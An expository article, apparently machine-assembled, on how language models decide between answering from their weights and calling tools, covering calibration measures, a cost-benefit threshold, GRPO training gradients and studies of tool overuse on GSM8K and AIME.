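# Tool use and delegation: decisions that depend on a model knowing its own reliability

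## The choice between answering directly and calling for help

A large language model answers questions from its trained weights, and most current models can also use outside tools. A developer gives the model a list of tools, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter. The model can then write a tool call, which is a structured request to an outside program. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context. In many systems, the model decides for each question whether to call a tool.

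A model with a search tool can answer "What is the capital of France?" from its parametric knowledge, meaning whatever it can recall or work out from its weights alone, so a search would only add delay and expense. It needs the tool for "What is the weather in Paris today?", because today's weather is newer than its weights and an unaided answer could only be a guess. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same pair of questions to introduce two errors. Tool overuse means calling a tool when the unaided answer would have been as good or better, once the delay and expense of the call are counted. Tool underuse means answering unaided when a call would have raised the chance of success by enough to justify its delay and expense. Both errors can occur in any kind of delegation, whether the help comes from a program, a subagent (a separate model run that the main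 model starts), a different model or a person.

Most questions fall somewhere between those a model always answers correctly and those it never does. A model asked ten times for the birth year of a minor composer may give the right year six times. Its unaided success rate on that question is then 0.6, and its aided success rate is the share of correct answers it gives when it uses the tool. The knowledge boundary between what a model can and cannot answer alone is therefore gradual, and the choice depends on whether the tool raises the success rate enough to justify the time and money it takes to use.

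### When a call is worth its cost

Write *p* for the unaided success rate, *q* for the aided one and *V* for the value of a correct answer. Let *c* be the cost of the call in money, waiting time and context space, in the same units as *V*. Answering directly is worth *pV* on average, and calling is worth *qV* − *c*. The call pays only if *qV* − *c* > *pV*, which rearranges to

*q* − *p* > *c* / *V*

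A tool call is worthwhile if it raises the success rate by more than the cost of the call divided by the value of a correct answer. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition. If a correct answer is worth a dollar and a search costs ten cents, the search must add more than ten percentage points. If the answer is worth a hundred dollars, the search needs to add only more than a tenth of a point. The right rate of calling therefore depends on what calls cost and what correct answers are worth, and a model that searches constantly in a legal research product may be behaving well.

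Whether a model should call a tool depends on whether the tool would help, as well as on whether the model already knows the answer. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates the need for a tool (the model does poorly alone) from its utility (the model does better with it). Need limits utility, because a tool can only repair answers that would otherwise be wrong. When *c*/*V* is 0.10, a call isn't justified on a question that the model gets right more than nine times in ten, however good the tool is. But a low *p* doesn't guarantee a gain. If the search engine has nothing on the minor composer either, *q* is as low as *p* and the call is wasted.

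The model has to choose using estimates of *p* and *q*, and an error in either estimate can flip the choice. Zeng and colleagues propose two such errors to explain the overuse they measured in mathematics: underrating the knowledge already in the weights, and treating the tool's output as nearly certain to be right. Errors too small to change the choice separately can change it together. Suppose *p* is 0.95, *q* is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.10. If the model estimates *p* at 0.85 and gets *q* right, its estimated gain from calling is zero. If it estimates *q* at 0.97 and gets *p* right, its estimated gain is 0.02. In both cases it answers directly. If it makes both mistakes, the estimated gain is 0.12, which exceeds the threshold, so it makes a call that lowers its chance of success by ten percentage points. Overestimating *p* or underestimating *q* produces underuse.

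### A worked example

Suppose half of a model's questions are easy and half are hard, and its unaided success rate is 0.95 on the easy ones and 0.20 on the hard ones. With a tool, its success rate is 0.85 on both. A correct answer scores 1, and each tool call subtracts 0.10. Calling the tool therefore lowers the expected score on an easy question from 0.95 to 0.75 and raises it on a hard one from 0.20 to 0.75. The average scores of four policies over all the questions are as follows.

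| Policy | Score when a call costs 0.10 | Score when calls are free |
|---|---|---|
| Never call | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| Always call | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Call on the hard half only | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Call on the easy half only | 0.475 | 0.525 |

As the last row shows, a model that calls the tool on half of its questions, as many as the best policy does, can still score below a model with no tool if it picks the wrong questions.

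If the model knows only its overall success rate, it estimates 0.575 for every question. The estimated gain from a call is then 0.85 − 0.575 = 0.275, well above the threshold, so it always calls and scores 0.75. It would score the same with no estimate and a fixed habit of calling. Telling the easy half of the questions from the hard half would add 0.10. Half of that gain would come from not spending money on needless calls, and the other half from easy questions that the tool would otherwise have turned from right to wrong.

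Even when calls are free, always searching isn't quite a safe default. A search can return an outdated page, or one about a different person with the same name, and the model may use it in place of a correct memory. On a task that asks for descriptions of people, places and other entities, Wu and colleagues found that forced searching lowered the factual accuracy score of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 32% of the 150 questions where it already scored high without help. Searching raised the score on 44% of the other 350.

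Their results for whole policies are similar to those in the table above. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 with no search, 0.86 when it had to search every time and 0.85 when it chose for itself. An ideal chooser that could see both outcomes in advance would have scored 0.94. GPT-5.5 searched on 32% of the questions and the ideal chooser on 39%, so GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have, but its choices of when to search did not improve its score. Two smaller models made the same choice on every question. Mistral Small 3.1 never searched and scored 0.70, when always searching would have scored 0.83. Llama 3.2 3B always searched and scored 0.70, when an ideal chooser would have scored 0.83.

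Part of the gap to the ideal is luck, which self-knowledge can't remove. In the worked example with free calls, a model that knew its own success rates perfectly would score 0.90. A chooser that saw the outcomes of both the unaided and the aided attempt would fail only when both were wrong, so it would score about 0.94 if those failures are independent. GPT-5.5 ran with random sampling, so some of its shortfall is probably luck. Wu and colleagues describe the ideal as an upper bound, not a policy anyone could deploy.

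### Calibration and discrimination

The model that estimates a 0.575 chance of being right on every question is, in one sense, perfectly accurate about itself, because it gets 57.5% of them right. This agreement between estimated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by estimate, finds the gap in each bin between the average estimate and the share correct, and averages the gaps.

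The model lacks discrimination, the ability to rank the questions it will get right above those it will get wrong. The standard measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got right had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen question it got wrong, with ties counting as half. A model that gives every question the same estimate produces only ties and scores 0.5, which is chance, while a perfect ranking scores 1.

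A model that knows its own reliability exactly can still have an AUROC below 1. If it correctly estimates a 0.95 chance of success on the easy half of the questions and 0.20 on the hard half, its AUROC is about 0.88, because it sometimes fails an easy question and sometimes gets a hard one right by luck. A published AUROC below 1 can therefore reflect chance in the individual attempts as well as poor self-knowledge.

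Discrimination alone isn't enough either. With the tool at 0.85 and a threshold of 0.10, the model should call whenever *p* is below 0.75. Consider these three models:

- One estimates 0.95 and 0.20, calls on the hard half and scores 0.85.
- An underconfident one estimates 0.60 and 0.10, always calls and scores 0.75.
- An overconfident one estimates 0.98 and 0.80, never calls and scores 0.575.

All three rank the questions identically, so they have the same AUROC. An engineer could correct the underconfident and overconfident models by rescaling their estimates, without changing the models themselves. Rescaling can't help the model that estimates 0.575 for every question, because its estimates contain no information about which questions it is more likely to get right. The rule doesn't require precise estimates, since any estimate on the correct side of 0.75 gives the correct choice.

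In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) made such a correction to the older OpenAI model GPT-4o on four-option factual questions. They used temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores for the options by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant above 1 makes extreme probabilities less extreme. The best value was 4.1, which reduced the calibration error to 0.046. The AUROC was 0.90, which they treat as unaffected because rescaling is meant to change the confidence values but not their order.

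### Three places to look for a self-estimate

Researchers can't directly see a model's estimate of its own reliability, so they infer it in one of three ways. They can ask the model for a number or a phrase such as "almost certain". They can read the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, such as the probability of the option it picked. Or they can observe whether it answers, declines or calls for help. They compare each of these with the model's measured success rate without help, which takes a lot of computation to estimate accurately. Zeng and colleagues, for example, sampled 1,024 answers to each question.

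An action is the hardest of these to interpret because it shows only which side of the threshold the model fell on. A needless search might come from underestimating *p*, overestimating *q*, or estimating both well but ignoring the time and expense of searching.

A model's stated confidence can also differ from the confidence its output probabilities imply. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) had four models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. Each model was later shown its own answer and could either commit to it in a reply to a fictitious user or reply that it didn't know. Output probabilities separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. But stated confidence was good at predicting the later decision to commit. When models rated their confidence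 on a scale of phrases, the AUROC for that decision exceeded the AUROC for correctness by 0.05 to 0.26 in all eight combinations of model and question set. Output probabilities showed no such advantage in seven of the eight.

If the decision to commit is simply a cut-off applied to the stated confidence, that confidence will predict the decision better than it predicts correctness, even if it is a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran tested this explanation by removing from the stated confidence everything it shared with the output probabilities. The remainder still predicted the decision but predicted correctness at near chance, which fits a readiness to commit to the answer better than it fits a noisy estimate of correctness.

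How closely actions follow estimates is less settled. Kumaran and colleagues shifted the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, along a direction associated with high or low confidence. The share of questions it declined fell from 66.5% at the strongest push toward low confidence to 7.0% at the strongest push toward high confidence, so confidence seems to be a cause of declining. They also tested a simple form of delegation, telling models to answer only above a given confidence and otherwise to choose an option that stood for asking an all-knowing model for advice. Models asked more often as the threshold rose, although Gemma complied only after the prompt was reworded.

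*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found worse results when models were told the penalty for a wrong answer but had to work out the confidence threshold themselves. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and declining earns 0, a model should answer only when its confidence is at least λ/(1+λ). That is 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100. The models almost never declined, whatever the penalty. When a simple program applied the formula to the models' stated confidence, GPT-5-nano's penalty-adjusted score on a very hard exam rose from −0.688 to −0.004.

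These findings can be roughly reconciled. A model may have an estimate good enough to sort its answers, and may follow a cut-off it is given, but still fail to derive the cut-off from the stakes. This is a guess, because the two teams tested different models. For tool calls, it would mean that a model with a sound *p* could still decide badly if it ignores *c*/*V*.

### Models that predict which questions they can answer

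The starting point for most of this work is Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. They trained models to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone and before any attempt. For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were correct, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", so the model learned its own success rate as a fraction. On new trivia questions a model with 52 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.864 and was very well calibrated. (They counted a question as known if more than half of the samples were correct, which removes most of the luck that held the ideal AUROC to 0.88 above.)

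The predictor had never trained on arithmetic, and there it ranked questions well but gave less accurate probabilities than on trivia. AUROC was even higher, at 0.928, but the Brier score, the average squared gap between estimate and outcome, was worse (0.194 against 0.151, where lower is better). On a story-completion task, the predictor gave low estimates to nearly everything, and AUROC fell to 0.606. Training on all the task types fixed most of these failures.

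One of their examples closely resembles the tool decision. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model put its chance of answering at 18%. With a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame placed before the question, the estimate rose to 78%. Those are in effect estimates of *p* and *q*, but this model already had the article, whereas a model deciding whether to search has to guess what the search will find. Wu and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they trained small classifiers on models' internal states, which predicted need better than the models' own reports did but did not reliably predict utility.

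A model seems to have at most a small advantage over other models in predicting its own success. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size with different training data, and found that each rated its chance of success about six points higher on the questions that it alone got right. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B learned to predict their own and each other's successes, and neither had an advantage in predicting its own. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found in *Masked by Consensus* that models agree in about 80% of cases on which factual questions they get right, so one model's difficulties are a good guide to another's. On the factual questions where two models differed, a model's own internal states predicted its success about 5% better than the other model's did. They found no such advantage in mathematics.

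The decision rule needs an accurate estimate of the model's chance of success, which doesn't have to come from privileged access. A general sense of how hard a question is supplies much of that estimate, but it is less reliable for questions that this particular model happens to have learned or missed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every model they tested was overconfident when predicting its success on coding tasks, though most could still rank the tasks by likely success better than chance.

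### Rollouts, RLVR and GRPO

Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied models that had only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict human text. They also briefly tested models trained further on human feedback. These were poorly calibrated, but a single temperature adjustment largely fixed the problem. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways such an adjustment couldn't fix. Reinforcement learning is now the usual way to teach models to use tools.

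In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A rollout is one complete attempt, including any tool calls. Training is on-policy when the attempts come from the current version of the model rather than an older copy or a human. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores attempts with an automatic check, such as comparing the final answer with a known solution or running a program against tests.

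Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for RLVR. The model attempts the same question several times, and GRPO compares the reward for each attempt, or rollout, with the group's mean. For example, if six of eight rollouts are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.75. Each correct rollout is then 0.25 above the mean and each wrong one 0.75 below. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, then makes the text of above-average rollouts more likely and that of below-average ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the rewards provide no training signal. The mean is also a rough measure of the model's current success rate on that question, and when some rollouts in a group search and others don't, GRPO compares the two ways of answering.

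The plain version of RLVR uses an outcome-only reward, which depends on the final answer and ignores how many calls came before it. In the decision rule, this sets *c* to zero. Zeng and colleagues point out that a call is then worth making whenever it helps at all, even if it raises the chance of success by one in ten thousand, so constant calling can be rational for a model trained on this reward. The reward still favours answering directly when a call makes success less likely, as on the easy half of the worked example, where the tool lowers the success rate from 0.95 to 0.85. But it gives no reason to avoid calls on questions where the tool makes no difference.

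## How reinforcement learning could teach a model its own limits

When GRPO compares attempts that use a tool with attempts that don't, how well the model scores without the tool depends on what it currently knows. The reward therefore contains information about the model that no human teacher has, and a policy gets more reward if it can distinguish the questions it answers well from those it answers badly.

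John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made an early version of this argument in a 2023 talk about invented answers, reported by The Decoder. For example, a trainer might fine-tune a model on human-written answers, one of which says that the spin-off film about Han Solo is called *Solo*. If the model saw that fact in its pretraining data, it learns to answer from what it knows, but if it didn't, it learns to answer confidently whether or not it knows. The trainer can't tell which of these the model has learned. Schulman thought that imitation can teach a model how to express uncertainty, while reinforcement learning can teach it when to do so.

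Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, spells the argument out. Invented answers are usually wrong, so in the long run they score badly, and the model should drift towards relying on its own knowledge or abstaining. He suggests a high score for a correct answer, a fairly low one for "I don't know" and a strongly negative one for an error. A tool call can take the place of "I don't know" here, because its payoff depends much less on the model's memory. (That step is an inference; Goldberg was writing about abstention.)

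A commenter under Goldberg's post objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, models trained on human feedback made things up more often than models trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. Another replied that this held only for the largest model. Schulman conceded that human raters reward what sounds convincing, which would weaken the penalty for a confident error. Checking answers automatically, as in RLVR, avoids that problem where such checks are possible.

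### Matching calls to the knowledge boundary

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Agents as Tool-Use Decision-Makers*, apply a similar idea to tools. They argue that a model should stop reasoning alone and call for help at the limit of its knowledge. A later revision of the paper states this as a threshold rule. At each step, the agent estimates its chance of solving the task by reasoning alone and calls a tool if the estimate is below α. Each tool result changes the estimate for the next step.

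They regard reinforcement learning as a natural way to teach this, because the model learns from the results of its own actions. Demonstrations are usually written as if every model had the same abilities, yet a call that a small model needs may be redundant for a larger one. They also warn that rewarding only correctness lets wasteful habits persist.

Their rule differs from comparing *q* − *p* with *c*/*V*. They hold that a call is justified only when internal reasoning can't finish the task, and they say explicitly that the reason is not to save money or time. But a threshold on *p* alone ignores how good the tool is. To maximise expected value, a model should call the tool when *p* is below *q* − *c*/*V*. If *c*/*V* is 0.10, that threshold is 0.85 for a topic on which the search engine succeeds 95% of the time and 0.20 for one on which it succeeds 30% of the time. A model that is 40%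 reliable on both topics should therefore search on the first and answer directly on the second, but a single α would make it do the same on both.

The disagreement is partly about which downsides of delegation to count. Wang, Qian and colleagues think needless delegation also stops a model from developing its own skill, which would be a reason to delegate less even if calls were free. They argue for this effect but don't measure it, and *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) describes such work as giving a conceptual account of the boundary without examining the model's internal workings.

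### The gradient for a two-action policy

Standard policy-gradient algebra, applied to the earlier worked example, gives the direction and strength of the training pressure. This calculation doesn't come from any of the works named above.

Take a policy that calls the tool with probability π and otherwise answers directly. A correct answer scores 1 and a call subtracts *c*, so the expected reward is

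*J* = π(*q* − *c*) + (1 − π)*p*

The network sets π through a raw score *z*, called the logit, with π = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A higher logit means more calls. The slope of π with respect to *z* is π(1 − π), which gives

d*J*/d*z* = π(1 − π) × (*q* − *c* − *p*)

The second factor is the net gain from calling, so training raises the logit where that gain is positive and lowers it where it is negative. The training program updates the logit from single attempts and never computes the gain itself. An attempt that earns reward *r* moves the logit by (1 − π)*r* if the model called and by −π*r* if it answered directly. Averaged over many attempts, these steps give the formula. The unaided success rate affects training only through how often direct attempts succeed, so nobody has to label a question as known or unknown.

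The table gives the gradient under several conditions, starting from the worked example's success rates (0.85 with the tool; without it, 0.20 on hard questions and 0.95 on easy ones).

| Situation | Hard questions | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Call costs 0.10, π = 0.5 | +0.1375 | −0.05 |
| Calls free, π = 0.5 | +0.1625 | −0.025 |
| Calls free, tool raised to 0.95 on easy questions, π = 0.5 | +0.1625 | 0 |
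| Call costs 0.10, π = 0.99 | +0.0054 | −0.0020 |
| Call costs 0.10, π = 0.5, unaided rate on hard questions now 0.80 | −0.0125 | −0.05 |

In the top row, repeated steps push the policy as intended, towards calling when questions are hard and answering directly when they are easy, which is the best policy available. In a real language model, the choice to call spans several words and uses weights shared with everything else the model does, so the formula gives only directions and relative sizes. The other rows, and one condition not in the table, show how the pressure can fail.

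### Where the pressure fails

**The model can't tell the questions apart.** If nothing inside the network differs between easy and hard questions, a single logit serves both and receives the average gradient, (0.1375 − 0.05)/2, or about +0.044, so the policy learns to call the tool on every question. With the same success rates, if fewer than about 27% of the questions were hard, the average gradient would be negative and the model would learn never to call it.

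A model that always calls a tool may still have some information about its own limits. Suppose an internal signal correctly sorts 80% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones. Then 20% of the questions that look easy are hard. This is below the 27% threshold, so the policy learns to answer the easy-looking questions directly and scores 0.775, compared with 0.75 for always calling. If the signal sorts only 70% correctly, 30% of the easy-looking questions are hard, and the policy scores better by calling every time.

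The pseudonymous blogger kalomaze describes a similar problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, which covers training Qwen3-8B to stop inventing facts about researchers who don't exist. In early runs, with unequal numbers of questions about real and invented people, the model also became more likely to deny knowledge of real people. Balancing the two kinds of question and changing the reward's target produced a model that distinguished real people from invented ones. Because both changes were made together, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the balancing.

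**Calls are free and the tool is never worse.** On easy questions, the gradient is negative in the table's second row, where the tool does harm, but zero in the third, where skipping the call earns no extra reward. The policy on easy questions can still change, because the gradient from hard questions updates weights that the model also uses on easy ones.

Srinivasan built a small version of this situation in *Learning When to Use Tools*, a Stanford course project. A network of about 6,000 parameters could use a calculator, use a lookup tool, pause or answer immediately. Without tools, its success rate was 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1, depending on the task's difficulty, and the right tools raised it to about 1. When rewarded for correct answers, with only a tiny penalty for each step, the network made 1.32 tool calls per task. This was about the same as the 1.30 made by a policy that always used the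 right tools, which averaged more than one call because some tasks needed two.

With a penalty of 0.10 per call, the network stopped using tools on easy tasks but kept using them on medium and hard ones. At 0.50 it used them only on hard tasks. At 1.00 it never used them, and accuracy fell to the unaided average of 0.535. This order follows the formula closely, as expected in an environment designed around fixed success rates, but it is weak evidence about language models. Zeng and colleagues did train language models, and found that they made many more tool calls when rewarded for correctness alone.

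**The policy already calls almost every time.** At π = 0.99 the factor π(1 − π) is 0.0099, about 1/25 of its value at π = 0.5. The policy rarely samples the direct answer, so training gives little evidence of how good that answer would have been. In a GRPO group of eight attempts, there is a 92% chance that all eight call the tool, leaving no direct answer for comparison. Likewise, a model that almost never calls the tool gives little evidence about calling it. Goldberg saw this problem with abstention, since a model that never produces "I don't know" gives the trainer nothing to reward. He suggested starting with some supervised examples. For tools, a trainer could also withhold the tool on some attempts.

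Training changes what the model can do alone. Suppose practice raises its unaided success rate on the hard questions from 0.20 to 0.80. The model should answer alone when that rate is above 0.75, so calling the tool was right before and is now slightly wasteful. On-policy training registers the change, because the gradient always uses the current model's success rate. But if the policy has meanwhile settled at 99% calls, the correction is about 25 times weaker than it would be at 50%, and after training stops there is no correction. The model then keeps calling the tool at a rate that suited its earlier ability.

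How much reinforcement learning changes a model's success rate without tools is an empirical question. Wang, Qian and colleagues describe internal ability as relatively stable after pretraining, which is in tension with their claim that delegation holds it back. Zeng and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning rarely lets a model solve problems its base version could never solve. Even so, training may raise the success rate on a problem from one in ten to nine in ten, which is a large change when the model is deciding whether to call a tool.

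### Choosing well without an estimate to report

The derivation requires only that the model's logit have the right sign, not that the model represent a value for *p*. Srinivasan's network received each task's difficulty as part of its input and learned which action was profitable for each difficulty label, so it became selective without learning anything about itself.

A language model could learn that it does better with a tool on long multiplications and questions about last week's events. These cues indicate only how hard a question is in general, so they work only as long as the generally hard questions are also the ones the model tends to get wrong.

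Psychologists have the same difficulty with animals. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* describes an experiment in which monkeys made a judgement, such as which line was longest, and then bet on whether they were right. The task measures the accuracy of choices, whereas the usual human version asks for a verbal judgement of confidence. *Knowing Ourselves Together* notes that learning which actions are rewarded, without a model of why, may be enough to explain what animals do, and that behaviour alone rarely settles the question.

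Researchers have tried to narrow down the explanation for the animals' behavior by moving them to new tasks, or by withholding feedback until the end of a block of trials. According to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, most researchers now accept that simple association can't explain everything the animals do. The new-task test also applies directly to language models, because a habit of calling tools based on surface cues should fail when those cues change.

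*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) traces the decision to call a tool to a compact direction in a model's internal activity. The text surrounding a request in an agent's prompt sets a default to call, and the meaning of the request can suppress that default. A model that works this way could choose well from the question alone, without estimating its own reliability, though such an estimate might contribute to the suppression.

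A reward for correct answers also does nothing to improve a model's reports about itself. If the model writes that it is 60% sure and then answers, the checker scores only the answer. To get usable reports, a trainer has to reward the reports themselves. *KnowRL* (2025) does this by rewarding precise and consistent estimates of the model's own knowledge.

### What the argument predicts

If the derivation describes real training, rewarding only correctness should make a model call the tool more often, even on questions it answers well unaided, except where the tool does noticeable harm. A penalty per call should remove the least useful calls first, and too large a penalty should remove useful ones as well. A model that can't tell which questions it needs the tool for will instead raise or lower its call rate on all questions alike. An experiment can't distinguish these cases by the total number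 of calls, so it has to compare the call rate on each question with the model's unaided success rate on that question.

A model that always trains with a tool will probably be slow to notice changes in its unaided ability. Researchers can check this by testing successive versions without the tool. What a model says about needing help may not match what it does, because a reward for correct answers doesn't require the two to agree. If the model's stated estimate of its chance of success does control whether it gets help, changing the estimate should change that choice, and raising the penalty for failure should make the model decline more tasks at the same level of confidence. Subagents usually cost far more to run than a calculator, so if the reward counts that cost, a well-trained model should delegate to them only when they greatly improve its chance of success.

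## Mathematics models with a Python interpreter

Mathematics makes it easy to compare how often a model calls a tool on a question with how often it answers correctly without the tool. A program can mark the answers, so researchers can run a model on the same problem hundreds of times. Zeng and colleagues compared the two rates for 16 models that could write and run Python code. They used the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students.

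### Sorting questions by unaided accuracy

Each model first attempted every question eight times without the interpreter. If at least half of the attempts were right, Zeng and colleagues called the question simple for that model, and otherwise complex. On GSM8K, 1,260 questions were simple and 59 complex for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while 1,092 were simple and 227 complex for the small open model Llama 3.2 3B. Each model then attempted every question eight more times with the interpreter available and decided whether to use it.

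The table gives average GSM8K accuracy and calls per question for three groups: six frontier models, six open-weight models, and four models trained with RLVR to use an interpreter.

| Group | Simple: no tool | Simple: tool available | Calls | Complex: no tool | Complex: tool available | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 93.20% | 86.40% | 0.53 | 16.42% | 45.97% | 0.58 |
| Open | 95.75% | 81.27% | 0.86 | 14.08% | 15.58% | 0.93 |
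| RLVR-trained | 93.21% | 89.92% | 1.42 | 18.34% | 29.09% | 1.57 |

A model that called the interpreter only when it needed help would make far more calls on complex questions than on simple ones, but none of the groups did. The models made more calls on competition problems than on word problems, with frontier models averaging 1.22 calls on simple AIME problems and 1.81 on complex ones. However, the models made nearly the same number of calls on word problems they could solve as on those they couldn't.

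In all three groups, accuracy on simple questions fell when the interpreter was available. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.28% to 95.01%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the extra text from needless calls disrupts the model's reasoning. They also ran a standard test in which every available tool is irrelevant to the request, so the right response is to make no call. Frontier models passed 80.2% of the time and open models 62.5%.

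### How much harm the interpreter does

The split exaggerates both the harm on simple questions and the benefit on complex ones, because the same eight attempts determined both a question's group and its score without the interpreter. If a model gets a question right exactly half the time, chance determines the question's group. Its recorded score averages 0.61 if it lands in the simple group and 0.31 if it lands in the complex group, but eight new attempts would average 0.50 in either case. An interpreter that had no effect would therefore appear to lower scores on such questions by 11 points in the simple group and raise them by 19 points in the complex group.

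Combining the two groups removes this bias. Zeng and colleagues give the number of simple and complex questions for 15 of the 16 models, which is enough to calculate each model's accuracy on all of GSM8K. By that calculation, the interpreter lowered accuracy for 13 of the 15. GPT-5.2 lost 3.8 points and the open model Qwen3-8B lost 1.5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro lost 2.2 points overall, compared with 11.5 on its simple questions, partly because the interpreter helped it on complex ones.

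Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the two models that gained, rose from 36% to 70%. An unaided score of 36% on grade-school problems isn't believable for a recent commercial model, so something probably went wrong in collecting or marking its answers.

The score with the interpreter available mixes attempts that used it with attempts that didn't, so it is also not the aided success rate *q* in the decision rule. GPT-5.2 made 0.10 calls per simple question, so at most a tenth of its attempts included a call. If calls alone caused its 4.3-point loss, more than four in ten of the attempts with a call must have gone from right to wrong.

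Listing tools in the prompt may itself cause some of the loss in accuracy. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, gave six models 500 questions that needed no tool. They then repeated each question with a tool from the same subject that couldn't answer it, such as a weather lookup for a question about layers of the atmosphere. Correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of attempts. For example, it could name an anemometer without the tool, but with the weather lookup it replied that it could only provide weather information. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS 20B lost almost no accuracy. A Python interpreter implies a broader role than a weather lookup does, so the effect in mathematics is probably smaller. Still, some of the loss that Zeng and colleagues attribute to overuse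 may occur without any tool calls.

The complex questions of the strongest models are doubtful for a different reason. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked 300 GSM8K questions and marked 27 as badly written or having the wrong answer in the key, although elsewhere they put the rate at 5%. GPT-5.2's complex questions make up 4.5% of the set. Many of them may have no correct answer, in which case calling the interpreter would not help and GPT-5.2 was right to make few calls.

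### Estimating competence from 1,024 attempts

Eight attempts at a question with a true success rate of 0.5 give an estimate with a standard error of about 18 percentage points. To study interpreter calls more closely, Zeng and colleagues ran each question 1,024 times without the interpreter, which cuts that error to under 2 points. They sorted the questions from all three tests into 11 bins by the share of correct answers, and with this many attempts chance has very little effect on the sorting. They then measured accuracy and interpreter calls in eight separate attempts with the interpreter available.

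Zeng and colleagues count a question as within a model's ability if at least one of the 1,024 attempts succeeds. This is too generous for AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would get nearly two-thirds of the problems right at least once. The share of attempts that succeed is more informative, though they accept that it doesn't show exactly when a call becomes worthwhile. They assume only that a model should call less often as its unaided success rate rises.

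They found no consistent relationship of that kind. Qwen3-8B averaged about 2.2 calls on questions it answered correctly more than 90% of the time, although access to the interpreter began to lower its accuracy once its unaided accuracy reached about 80%. Yet Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 Pro often made no call on questions they got right less than 20% of the time. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the models wrongly concluding that they had already solved the problem. Changing the overall call rate can't fix both errors, since lowering it would worsen the underuse and raising it would worsen the overuse.

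It is hard to judge how much the underuse hurts accuracy. The interpreter helped Qwen3-8B most on problems where its unaided success rate was between 0.2 and 0.4, and Gemini 3 Pro most at around 0.1 to 0.3. A model that almost never solves a problem unaided may be unable to work out what to compute, in which case code won't help. Qwen2.5-7B and the two Llama models were less accurate with the interpreter at every level of unaided success.

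The high call counts are uncertain because Zeng and colleagues give two incompatible figures for Qwen3-8B. In the simple/complex comparison, it made 0.56 calls per simple GSM8K question, and its reconstructed accuracy with the interpreter was 94.6%. In a later comparison on the same test, it made 2.2 calls and scored 86.1%. They don't explain the difference. A change of prompt or settings could produce it, in which case the amount of overuse would depend on much more than the model's estimate of its own knowledge. The bins also mix the benchmarks. GSM8K supplies 1,319 of the 1,379 questions and probably dominates the high bins, while the hard AIME problems fall mostly in the low ones, so differences between bins may reflect the kind of problem.

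For each question, Zeng and colleagues also computed the entropy of the 1,024 answers, which is higher when the answers disagree more. Entropy fell as accuracy rose. Repeated sampling is therefore a good source of information about a model's reliability, but a model deciding whether to call the interpreter during a single attempt doesn't see its other attempts.

### Calls under an outcome-only reward

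The RLVR-trained models averaged 1.42 calls per simple question and the open models 0.86, which led Zeng and colleagues to suspect that the training caused the difference. The averages are weak evidence for this because one RLVR-trained model, ReTool-32B, averaged 3.09 calls. The other three averaged 0.87, almost the same as the open models.

The four models were also trained differently. The two ReTool models follow the recipe in *ReTool*. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned a model on worked solutions with code in place of hand calculation, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) started from a model that had only been pretrained and gave it no worked solutions. They discarded every training attempt containing a turn with neither complete code nor a final answer, which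 may have suppressed some useless behaviour.

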